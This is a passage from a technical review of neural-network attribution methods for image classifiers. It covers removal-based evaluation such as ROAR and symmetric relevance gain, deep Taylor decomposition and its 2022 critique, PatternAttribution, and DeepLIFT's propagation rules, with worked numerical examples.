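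The study tested the gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative signals at each ReLU) and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. None of the three did better than a random ranking. Two other methods did much better. Both combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. The study did not include LRP or DeepLIFT.

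Retraining, however, replaces the network whose prediction the heatmap explains. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR mostly shows how well a method finds the key features of the data set. Hooker and colleagues' own paper illustrates the difference with an artificial example that has sixteen features, four of which contain information about the label, and a ranking that deliberately puts those four last. When features are removed in this order, accuracy falls quickly without retraining, but with retraining it holds until removal reaches the informative features.

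Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking. But all sixteen features share a source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the twelve uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it. A faithful heatmap should give those twelve relevance because such a model depends on them, even though they contain no information about the label.

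Retraining creates other problems. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if two inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. For this reason, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced a test called ROAD, treats the information in the mask separately from the information in the pixel values.

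Smooth heatmaps also appear to have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which smoothing alone brought one method's heatmaps level with those of the two leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in both ROAR and ROAD.

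A response that takes less computation is to keep the original network and compare removing pixels in each heatmap's order with removing them in a random order, as Samek and colleagues did in 2015. If the output fell only because the images became strange, a random order should lower it just as fast. But this test works only if different orders produce equally strange images, and they don't. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that scattered removal, which isolates the remaining pixels from one another, lowers the output by more than the loss of information alone would.

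In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues filled the gaps less conspicuously with a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates missing pixels from the surrounding ones. Integrated gradients then produced the fastest initial drop in the network's score, but the drop later stagnated. Samek and colleagues connect this to adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network while the object stays visible. They did not see this effect with LRP or with occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time.

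### The value that replaces a pixel

Samek and colleagues chose random colours in 2015 because they considered a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Other studies use black, the mean colour or a blurred copy, and this choice can reverse a ranking of heatmaps. In the small network, suppose that removal sets an input to 2 instead of 0. Removing $x_1$ first now raises the output from 2 to 9, where it stays after $x_2$ is removed, and the AOPC is −4.67. Removing $x_2$ first leaves the output at 2 until $x_1$ is removed and it rises to 9, and the AOPC is −2.33. The heatmap that puts all relevance on $x_2$ therefore ranks first, although it ranked last when removal set inputs to 0.

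This happens even in linear models, which Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Back to the Baseline*. Replacing input $i$ with zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$, so gradient times input gives the optimal order. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change for the same model is $w_i/2$ whatever the input's value, so the optimal order depends on the gradient alone.

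They also tested 11 fill-ins on a ResNet-50 with about 14,000 explanations. The rankings from removal varied greatly. Rankings from insertion, which starts with a fully filled-in image and restores the most relevant pixels first, were more stable. But 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so Picard and colleagues consider that stability misleading. No fill-in they tried both removed information well and kept the images natural. They improved this trade-off by generating a fill-in for each network, designed to make the activations in the network's second-to-last layer zero.

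### Removing from both ends

Insertion and removal are not entirely separate tests, because inserting the most relevant pixels is the same as having removed the least relevant ones, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. If a heatmap is faithful, the output should drop quickly when the most relevant inputs are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first.

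The best-scoring explanation method often depends on whether the test removes the most or the least relevant regions first. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined five ways of filling the removed regions, four region sizes and two networks into 40 versions of the test, and ran them on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. When they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, integrated gradients ranked above LRP if the most relevant regions were removed first, but below it if the least relevant were. Filling the gaps with realistic content from a diffusion model reversed both results.

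Their explanation starts from a random order. Let $A_{\text{random}}$ be the average class probability during removal in random order, and let $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ be the averages when the most or the least relevant regions go first. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1,

$$A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}} \le A_{\text{random}}, \qquad A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}} \le 1 - A_{\text{random}}.$$

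If a fill-in disrupts the network so much that $A_{\text{random}}$ is near 0, even a perfect heatmap can hardly beat chance by removing the most relevant regions first. With a gentle fill-in, the other order has little room for improvement. Adding the two gains cancels $A_{\text{random}}$ and gives the symmetric relevance gain,

$$\mathrm{SRG} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}},$$

whose theoretical maximum is 1 for any fill-in. It produced 7 rankings across the 40 versions instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across versions fell from 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains to 0.0005. Samek and colleagues had already discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but nobody had taken it up.

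Blücher and colleagues then compared the methods on a ResNet-50, with images divided into 25 regions and inpainting as the fill-in:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, inpainting | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one region at a time, inpainting | 0.33 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

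Shapley values average the effect of removing a region over many combinations of other removed regions, which gives them an advantage in a removal test. Using the same fill-in for the explanation and the test raised their score from 0.40 to 0.47. Blücher and colleagues reply that Shapley values still came first with a mismatched fill-in. Matching the fill-in therefore doesn't fully explain their lead, but Shapley values with a mismatched fill-in still measure the effect of removals, so they keep their advantage in the test.

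LRP's 0.35 is more impressive because the method removes nothing and needs only one backward pass. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 on the small network, scored 0.05, so LRP's result probably depends on the choice of rules.

SRG scores still depend on the fill-in, though. Picard and colleagues tested SRG with more explanation methods and a wider choice of fill-ins, and the rankings still changed. In the small network, for example, a heatmap that ranks $x_1$ first has an SRG of 2.67 if removal sets an input to 0 and −2.33 if it sets it to 2. Combining the orders corrects for how much a fill-in disrupts the network in general, but different fill-ins can still push the output in opposite directions.

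More recent work therefore tends to report several measurements. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, uses AOPC alongside many other scores. Simple backward methods, including the gradient and gradient times input, ranked lowest on most of these scores, and occlusion was among the most consistent methods. *MambaLIFT* (2026) compares a reference-based method with a version of LRP on the image model VMamba. The test removed pixels from both ends of the ranking on 1,000 images and replaced them with the mean colour, a fill-in chosen in advance. The reference-based method had the larger area between the curves. A second run used blurred pixels to check whether the result depended on the fill-in. Both runs ranked pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, so a pixel that counted strongly against the class was removed as early as one that counted strongly for it.

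## Deep Taylor decomposition and its critique, 2015 to 2022

Pixel flipping can compare propagation rules, but it doesn't explain why a rule should take one form rather than another. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues tried to explain this with deep Taylor decomposition, which derives the rules by treating each step of relevance propagation as a Taylor expansion. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) concluded that this derivation can justify almost any heatmap.

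### Expanding the whole network

When a Taylor expansion starts from a root point, an input $\tilde x$ at which $f(\tilde x) = 0$, it divides the score among the inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x=\tilde x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \text{residual}.$$

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. The residual contains everything the linear approximation leaves out. Most of it involves several inputs at once, so it is hard to divide among them.

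For a photograph, a good root point is the same picture without the object. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this by blurring a building and leaving the trees and sky around it unchanged. The difference $x - \tilde x$ then contains only the building, so only its pixels can have relevance.

In the small network, the relevances depend heavily on the choice of root. The root nearest to the input (1, 2) is about (0.75, 2.09). The derivatives there are still 7 and −2.5, which gives relevances of 1.77 for $x_1$ and 0.23 for $x_2$. Although $x_2$ lowers the score, its relevance is positive because its value of 2 is slightly below the root's 2.09. If the root lies on the line from the input to the origin, very close to the origin, the result is gradient times input, 7 and −5. The point (−1, −2) is also a root because both hidden neurons are off there. But all derivatives there are zero, so neither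 input gets any relevance and the residual contains the whole score of 2.

In a deep network, even finding the nearest root is hard. The search needs many evaluations of the network and its gradient, and it can fail because the minimisation problem is not convex. Montavon and colleagues thought it required too much computation for their ImageNet networks. Expanding at a point just beside the image avoids the search, but the score there is almost the same as the image's, which leaves almost no difference to divide among the pixels.

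### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this difficult expansion with many easy ones. It treats the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below, expands that function around a root, and sends the first-order terms down as messages.

Montavon and colleagues start with a network that has one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that adds up their activations. The relevance of the output is $\sum_k a_k$. Since activations after a ReLU can't be negative, this sum has only one possible root, with all activations at zero. Expanding there gives $R_k = a_k$, and therefore

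$$R_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

If the neuron is off, it has no relevance to pass on. If it is on, $R_k$ is a linear function with derivatives $w_{jk}$, and its roots are easy to find. Choose a direction $v$ and move the activations along it to $\tilde a_j = a_j - t v_j$. The weighted sum reaches zero at $t = R_k / \sum_j v_j w_{jk}$, so the first-order terms are

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = w_{jk}(a_j - \tilde a_j) = \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k.$$

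The fractions sum to 1, so the messages conserve relevance. Because the denominator does not contain the bias, a negative bias causes no mismatch, unlike in the rules of Bach and colleagues.

Only the direction $v$ is still open, and Montavon and colleagues choose it according to which values the inputs can take. If an input can be any real number, they take the nearest root. It lies in the direction of the weights, $v_j = w_{jk}$, which gives the w² rule:

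$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_{j'} w_{j'k}^2}\,R_k.$$

In hidden layers the nearest root may contain negative activations, which a ReLU can't produce. The z+ rule therefore shrinks only the activations that have positive weights and leaves the others unchanged: $v_j = a_j$ where $w_{jk} > 0$, and $v_j = 0$ elsewhere. By the time these activations reach zero, only negative contributions remain, so the weighted sum must have crossed zero on the way. Inserting this direction gives

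$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k,$$

which for non-negative activations is LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

Pixels have a lowest value $l_j \le 0$ and a highest value $u_j \ge 0$. The zB rule moves pixels with positive weights towards the lowest value and pixels with negative weights towards the highest. The directions are $v_j = a_j - l_j$ and $v_j = a_j - u_j$ respectively, and the rule is

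$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - u_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} \big(a_{j'} w_{j'k} - l_{j'} w_{j'k}^+ - u_{j'} w_{j'k}^-\big)}\,R_k.$$

No numerator is negative, because every pixel lies within its range. A pixel with the value 0 can receive relevance, which is impossible under LRP-0.

The same formula also produces LRP-0 without the bias term, if $v_j = a_j$ and the root lies on the line to the origin. For the hidden neuron $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$, which has the value 1 at the input (1, 2), the four choices divide a relevance of 1 as follows:

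| Rule | Root point | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| z+ | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| zB, inputs from 0 to 4 | (0.67, 2.67) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All four are exact expansions of the same neuron. They differ only in the root.

Biases must not be positive because the z+ and zB rules need a root within the permitted range. A neuron that computes $\max(0, a_1 + a_2 + 1)$ from non-negative activations is never below 1, so it has no root to expand around. Montavon and colleagues recommend in their 2017 tutorial keeping biases at zero or below during training. For existing networks with positive biases, they treat the bias as an additional neuron in their 2015 paper, adding its positive part to the denominator so that it absorbs a share of the relevance.

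### Relevance models for deep networks

In the one-layer network, $R_k = a_k$ holds exactly. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it and may have no simple formula in terms of the activations below. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the true relevance with a relevance model, a function of the lower activations that is simple enough to expand in a Taylor series.

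They propose two. The min-max model is a small network trained to predict the relevance of neuron $k$:

$$\hat R_k = \sum_m \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j \theta_{jm} + c_m\Big), \qquad c_m = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l \phi_{lm} + d_m\Big).$$

Here $R_l$ are the relevances from the layer above, and training adjusts $\theta$, $\phi$ and $d$ to minimise the squared prediction error. The model has the same form as the one-layer network, and its bias $c_m$ is never positive, so the same rules apply. The bias also brings in information from higher layers, so it can switch off a feature that is present in the lower layer but matches nothing relevant above. The resulting heatmap conserves the score up to the prediction error.

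Training such models for every part of a large network would be laborious. The training-free model avoids it with an approximation, which the 2017 tutorial derives most clearly. Suppose that $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is positive and constant. Then

$$R_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} c_k + b_k c_k\Big),$$

which is an ordinary ReLU neuron with rescaled weights and bias. Montavon and colleagues call it a relevance neuron. The factor $c_k$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each message and cancels, so the rules stay as they were. After one step with the z+ rule, the relevance of a neuron in the next layer down is

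$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k.$$

This is again an activation times a positive factor. If $c_j$ is also roughly constant, the step can be repeated down to the input. Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ is roughly constant because $a_j$ affects it only indirectly, through two nested sums. The argument requires the z+ rule in every hidden layer, but the first layer can use the w² or zB rule.

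In a wide layer, one activation may have little effect on its own factor, but moving to a root point changes many activations together. In the small network, the z+ rule gives $h_1$ the whole score of 2, so $c = 2$ at the input (1, 2). The rule for the next step treats $c$ as fixed at 2 while $x_1$ falls to its root value of 0.5. However, $c$ has already dropped to 0.5 at $x_1 = 0.75$, and the true relevance of $h_1$ reaches zero at about $x_1 = 0.71$. This is an unfavourable case because the network has only two hidden neurons, but neither paper gives a bound on the error in larger networks.

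The tutorial also supports these rules by arguing that their heatmaps change smoothly with the input. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, gradient times input gives all the relevance to $x_1$ at the input (2.01, 2) and all of it to $x_2$ at (2, 2.01). Montavon and colleagues build this function from ReLU neurons, and on their network the z+ rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ relevances of 1.01 and 1 at the first input, and 1 and 1.01 at the second. For similar reasons, they divide a pooling neuron's relevance in proportion to the activations it pools, instead of giving it all to the largest one.

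### Handwritten digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits placed side by side. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Digits from 4 to 9 served as distractors. A good heatmap should assign relevance only to the digit to be detected.

All the methods tested put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Squared gradients gave uneven heatmaps and put some relevance on the empty border. Expanding the whole network gave selective but incomplete heatmaps and lost a large fraction of the score, even though the "root" only had to bring the output below a tenth of its original value. The w² rule conserved the score but gave blurred heatmaps that did not line up well with the strokes. This fits its formula, which ignores pixel values when dividing a neuron's relevance. The zB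 rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digit and followed its shape.

On a second network, with two such layers, the squared gradient and the expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps, while both relevance models gave results similar to those for the shallower network. The min-max model nearly conserved the score and the training-free model conserved it fully. Their heatmaps were of similar quality, so the extra training for the min-max model brought no visible benefit.

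These experiments mainly checked whether heatmaps are conservative and have no negative relevance. The training-free method guarantees both properties by construction, so passing the check confirms the algebra but is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to the model. Montavon and colleagues did not run a removal test in this paper and referred readers to a study by Samek and colleagues for comparisons with other methods.

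The ImageNet experiments used two existing networks, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet, with the zB rule in the first layer and z+ above it. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matches, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two. The method did less well on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background. On a volcano, relevance lay on both sides of the outline, which makes sense because detecting an edge requires comparing its two sides.

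The supplement compares deep Taylor decomposition with LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. The best LRP settings varied. Setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet but made the GoogleNet heatmaps too sparse and produced a lot of negative relevance on MNIST. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar throughout, but LRP heatmaps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for future work.

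### PatternAttribution

Deep Taylor decomposition chooses the root point by input domain and ignores what the training data look like. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues from Google Brain and TU Berlin argued that the choice should depend on the data. Their method, PatternAttribution, learns the root point from the data.

Their argument starts with a linear model. Suppose that each input is the sum of a signal, which depends on the quantity $y$ to be predicted, and a distractor, which does not:

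$$x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} y + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\epsilon.$$

The weights $w = (1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly, because subtracting the second input removes $\epsilon$. Only the first input contains any signal, yet both weights have the same magnitude. The weights mostly reflect the distractor that the model has to cancel, so they have to change if its direction changes.

If $y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 5$, then $x = (6, 5)$. LRP-0 gives relevances of 6 and −5, which come mostly from the distractor, and the w² rule gives 0.5 and 0.5. Kindermans and colleagues want 1 and 0, which deep Taylor decomposition gives if the root is the distractor alone, (5, 5). This point is a root because its output is zero, and subtracting it from the input leaves only the signal. They conclude that choosing a root amounts to estimating the distractor.

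To estimate it, they look for the direction in which the inputs vary together with the neuron's output $y = w^\top x$. In the linear case, this direction, the pattern, is

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

which is (1, 0) in the example if $y$ and $\epsilon$ are independent. A ReLU discards negative values, so a neuron only has to cancel the distractors that occur when it is on. PatternAttribution therefore uses a pattern from the inputs with positive output,

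$$p_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[xy] - w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over those inputs. The backward pass then works like the computation of a gradient, except that it replaces each weight by its product with the corresponding entry of $p_+$. These products sum to 1 for each neuron, so the score is conserved.

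Kindermans and colleagues evaluated estimates of the signal, $\hat s$, on VGG-16 by checking how well a linear function of the remainder $x - \hat s$ could still predict the neuron's output:

$$\rho = 1 - \max_v\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\ v^\top(x - \hat s)\big).$$

A high $\rho$ means that little information about the output is left over. In the higher layers, the weight direction, which corresponds to the w² rule, did barely better than a random direction. The learned patterns did much better. Learning them took three to four hours on four GPUs.

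In a removal test that replaced 9 by 9 pixel patches with their mean colour, PatternAttribution lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. But the simpler pattern from the covariance formula did worse than both the w² rule and LRP-0, although it had scored far better than the w² rule on $\rho$. So a good estimate of the signal at each neuron does not guarantee a good heatmap for the whole network. The comparison did not include the z+ rule, which deep Taylor decomposition uses in hidden layers.

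The linear example poses the same problem as Hooker and colleagues' sixteen features. The second input contains no information about $y$, but the model depends on it, because setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 6. A relevance of zero does not show this dependence.

Kindermans and colleagues also noticed that infinitely many estimates of the signal satisfy the basic conditions, so deep Taylor decomposition permits infinitely many rules. They added a criterion for choosing among them. Sixt and Landgraf later made this freedom to choose rules their main objection.

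### The 2022 critique

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that heatmaps from several methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution, do not depend on the parameters of later layers. This result prompted the critique by Sixt and Landgraf, who wanted to know how a method with a mathematical derivation could ignore part of the network. They point out that an overview from 2022 still listed LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among the reasons to trust it.

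Their analysis uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each linear region and changes at the border, where some neuron switches on or off. A first-order expansion has no residual if the root lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies in another region, the gradient there may be completely different and the error has no bound.

Splitting the expansion into layers does not enlarge this region. At the output, the relevance is the network's score, so the root must lie in the score's linear region. Each step down adds another layer of ReLUs, which can only divide the region further. Sixt and Landgraf prove this by induction over the layers. In deep networks the regions can be tiny, since their number can grow exponentially with depth.

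They then ask what happens when all roots lie where they should. Write $g_{jk}$ for the derivative of $R_k$ with respect to $a_j$, which is constant within a linear region. The relevance of neuron $j$ is

$$R_j(a) = \sum_k g_{jk}\big(a_j - \tilde a_j^{(k)}(a)\big),$$

where $\tilde a^{(k)}$ is the root for neuron $k$, which may depend on the activations. The next step down needs the derivative of this expression. By the product rule,

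$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i} = \sum_k g_{jk}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_j^{(k)}}{\partial a_i}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

If the roots don't move when the input changes slightly, the second term vanishes. Summing over $j$ then shows that the total relevance of a layer has the same gradient as the total relevance of the layer above. By the chain rule, this continues up to the output, so the gradient that arrives at the input is simply the gradient of the network. With one root $\tilde x$ at the input, the relevances are

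$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i),$$

and with $\tilde x = 0$ this is gradient times input. Fixed roots are a natural choice, for instance one root per linear region, but they lead back to the gradient, whose instability was a reason for developing the method.

If the roots do move, the second term stays, and nothing in the theory restricts it. The small network is enough to show the consequences. At the input (1, 2), where $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, the z+ rule expands the output at the root $\big(\tfrac13, 1\big)$. Now let the root depend on $h_2$:

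$$\tilde h_1 = \tfrac13 + s(h_2 - 1), \qquad \tilde h_2 = 3\tilde h_1.$$

The output is zero at all these points, whatever number $s$ is. At the input (1, 2) the root is always $\big(\tfrac13, 1\big)$, so $h_1$ always gets a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ gets 0. But as a function of the inputs, the relevance of $h_1$ is

$$R_{h_1} = 3(h_1 - \tilde h_1) = (6 + 3s)\,x_1 - (1.5 + 3s)\,x_2 - 1 + 3s.$$

With $s = -0.5$ this is $4.5x_1 - 2.5$, which depends only on $x_1$, so expanding it at the nearest root assigns the whole score to $x_1$. With $s = -2$ it is $4.5x_2 - 7$, and the whole score goes to $x_2$. Both heatmaps are conservative and contain no negative relevance, and in both cases the roots lie in the correct linear region.

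The proof shows that a bad heatmap can meet the conditions for a deep Taylor decomposition, so meeting them is not a reason to prefer one heatmap to another. It doesn't show that z+ heatmaps are arbitrary, because $s = -2$ is useful only as a demonstration and the rules researchers use don't exploit this freedom. The training-free model treats $c_k$ as constant, so it never computes how the roots move.

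Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the roots of the practical rules lie in the right region by computing them for a network with three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and no positive biases. They compared the network's gradient at 1,000 random inputs with its gradient at the corresponding roots. For every rule they tested, some roots had a different gradient and so lay outside the region. For LRP-γ, a later rule that gives extra influence to positive weights, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient when $\gamma = 1$. The true share inside the region may be lower, because two separate regions can have equal gradients. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the change from input to root explains nothing about the score.

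The network was small and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf reply, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also argue that deeper networks should be worse because they have more regions. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often roots leave the region in a trained image network or how much this changes the heatmap.

They also object to the requirement that biases be zero or negative. This requirement makes the output zero at the origin, but with a bias of −1 every neuron in the first layer is off there, so the gradient is zero and the origin is useless for a Taylor expansion. This is an argument against treating the origin as a root of the whole network. It is a weaker argument against the z+ rule for a single neuron, which uses the point where the neuron is just switching off and takes the derivative from the active side.

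Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but each expansion would then add another derivative. A network with $n$ layers would therefore need derivatives of order $n$, and it is unclear how these behave.

A limited search of preprints from November 2022 onwards turned up no published reply to the critique, though one may exist elsewhere.

### What the derivation still justifies

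The theory still holds for a single neuron. For an active ReLU neuron, each choice of direction gives an exact expansion, and the messages sum to the neuron's relevance. The z+, w² and zB rules also guarantee conservation and positivity without the disputed step. These properties hold whether or not the rules are interpreted as Taylor expansions, because the fractions they use to distribute relevance are never negative and sum to 1.

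The input domain rules out some roots, such as those with negative activations, and gives a sensible reason to treat pixels differently from hidden neurons. But it rarely leaves just one candidate, so it only partly justifies the choice of root. All four roots in the table for $h_1$ are non-negative inputs at which the neuron is zero, yet the share of the neuron's relevance they assign to $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 0.33. Shapley values, by contrast, are the only attributions that satisfy a particular set of four axioms, and Sixt and Landgraf note that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

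For a whole network, the derivation assumes that $c_k$ stays nearly constant on the way to the root, and the measurements on the random network make that doubtful. The justification for a rule therefore has to be how well its heatmaps perform. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues already recommends using the deep Taylor rules by default and, if the heatmaps are unsatisfactory, selecting another rule by pixel flipping.

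## DeepLIFT: explaining a difference from a reference, from 2016

Deep Taylor decomposition compares each neuron with a root point, where its relevance is zero. In DeepLIFT, the user chooses one reference input for the whole network, and the output for that input can have any value. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the actual output and this reference output.

### Saturation and thresholds

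Shrikumar and colleagues wanted to repair two failures of gradient-based methods. The first is saturation. Their example has two inputs and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1, then stays there. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$ both derivatives are zero, so gradient times input gives neither input any credit for the output of 1. Removing one input at a time also gives neither any credit, because the other input keeps the output at 1.

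The second failure occurs at thresholds, where a tiny change in the input can make its relevance jump. A ReLU with a bias of −10 computes $y = \max(0, x - 10)$. Just below $x = 10$, gradient times input is zero. At $x = 10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias.

### References and multipliers

To use DeepLIFT, we first run the reference input through the network and record every neuron's activation. Write $\Delta t$ for the difference between a neuron's actual activation and its reference activation. If the neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together determine $t$, DeepLIFT gives each a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ such that

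$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is conservation applied to a difference, so the total equals the score only if the reference output is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, groups it with LRP's conservation and the corresponding property of integrated gradients. All three properties fix the total but don't determine how to divide it among the inputs.

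The multiplier of $x$ is its contribution divided by its difference from the reference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a derivative, but for a finite step instead of an infinitely small one. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule,

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_k m_{\Delta y_k \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_k},$$

so one backward pass is enough. The chain rule preserves the total. Multiply both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and sum over $i$. The contributions to each $y_k$ add up to $\Delta y_k$, and the remaining sum $\sum_k m_{\Delta y_k \Delta z}\,\Delta y_k$ is $\Delta z$.

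What remains is a rule for each type of layer. For a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the Linear rule sets

$$C_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i.$$

The bias is the same for both inputs and drops out of the difference, so it never receives a contribution. For a function of a single number, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the average slope between the reference and the actual input:

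$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

If $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the derivative takes the place of this ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

With a reference of zero, these rules handle both examples. In the saturated network, the weighted sum inside $h$ falls from 1 to −1 while $h$ falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5 and each input contributes 0.5 to the output of 1. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, the contribution at $x = 10.01$ is 0.01, and it grows smoothly as $x$ increases.

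The first version of DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2016, also covers products of two neurons. For $y = x_1 x_2$ with reference values $x_1^0$ and $x_2^0$, the contribution of $x_1$ is $\Delta x_1\,(x_2^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta x_2)$, so the two inputs share the joint term $\Delta x_1 \Delta x_2$ equally.

In the small network from the first section, changing the input from a zero reference to (1, 2) raises both the weighted sum and the output of each hidden neuron from 0 to 1. Each neuron's multiplier is therefore 1, and Rescale gives 7 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$. LRP-0 and gradient times input give the same numbers, as they do in any ReLU network without biases if the reference is zero.

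### Inputs that cancel

The Rescale rule applies one average slope to everything that enters a neuron, which can hide an input. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

When $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 1$, with zero as the reference, the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2. Its multiplier is therefore 1, and its output consists of 3 from $i_1$ and −1 from $i_2$. Subtracting this output from $i_1$ leaves a contribution of 0 from $i_1$ and 1 from $i_2$, so $i_2$ gets all the credit, although the final output would also fall to 0 if $i_1$ did.

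Rescale is also unstable here. It assigns the two inputs contributions of 0 and 1 at (1.01, 1), but 1 and 0 at (1, 1.01). So the jumps that DeepLIFT removes for a single ReLU can return when inputs cancel.

The 2017 version added the RevealCancel rule to deal with such cases. Let $\Delta x^+$ be the sum of all positive contributions to a neuron's weighted sum, and $\Delta x^-$ the sum of all negative ones. With $x^0$ for the reference value of the weighted sum and $f$ for the activation function, the positive part contributes

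$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

and the negative part contributes

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big].$$

Each part's contribution is the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added second. The two parts have separate multipliers, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$.

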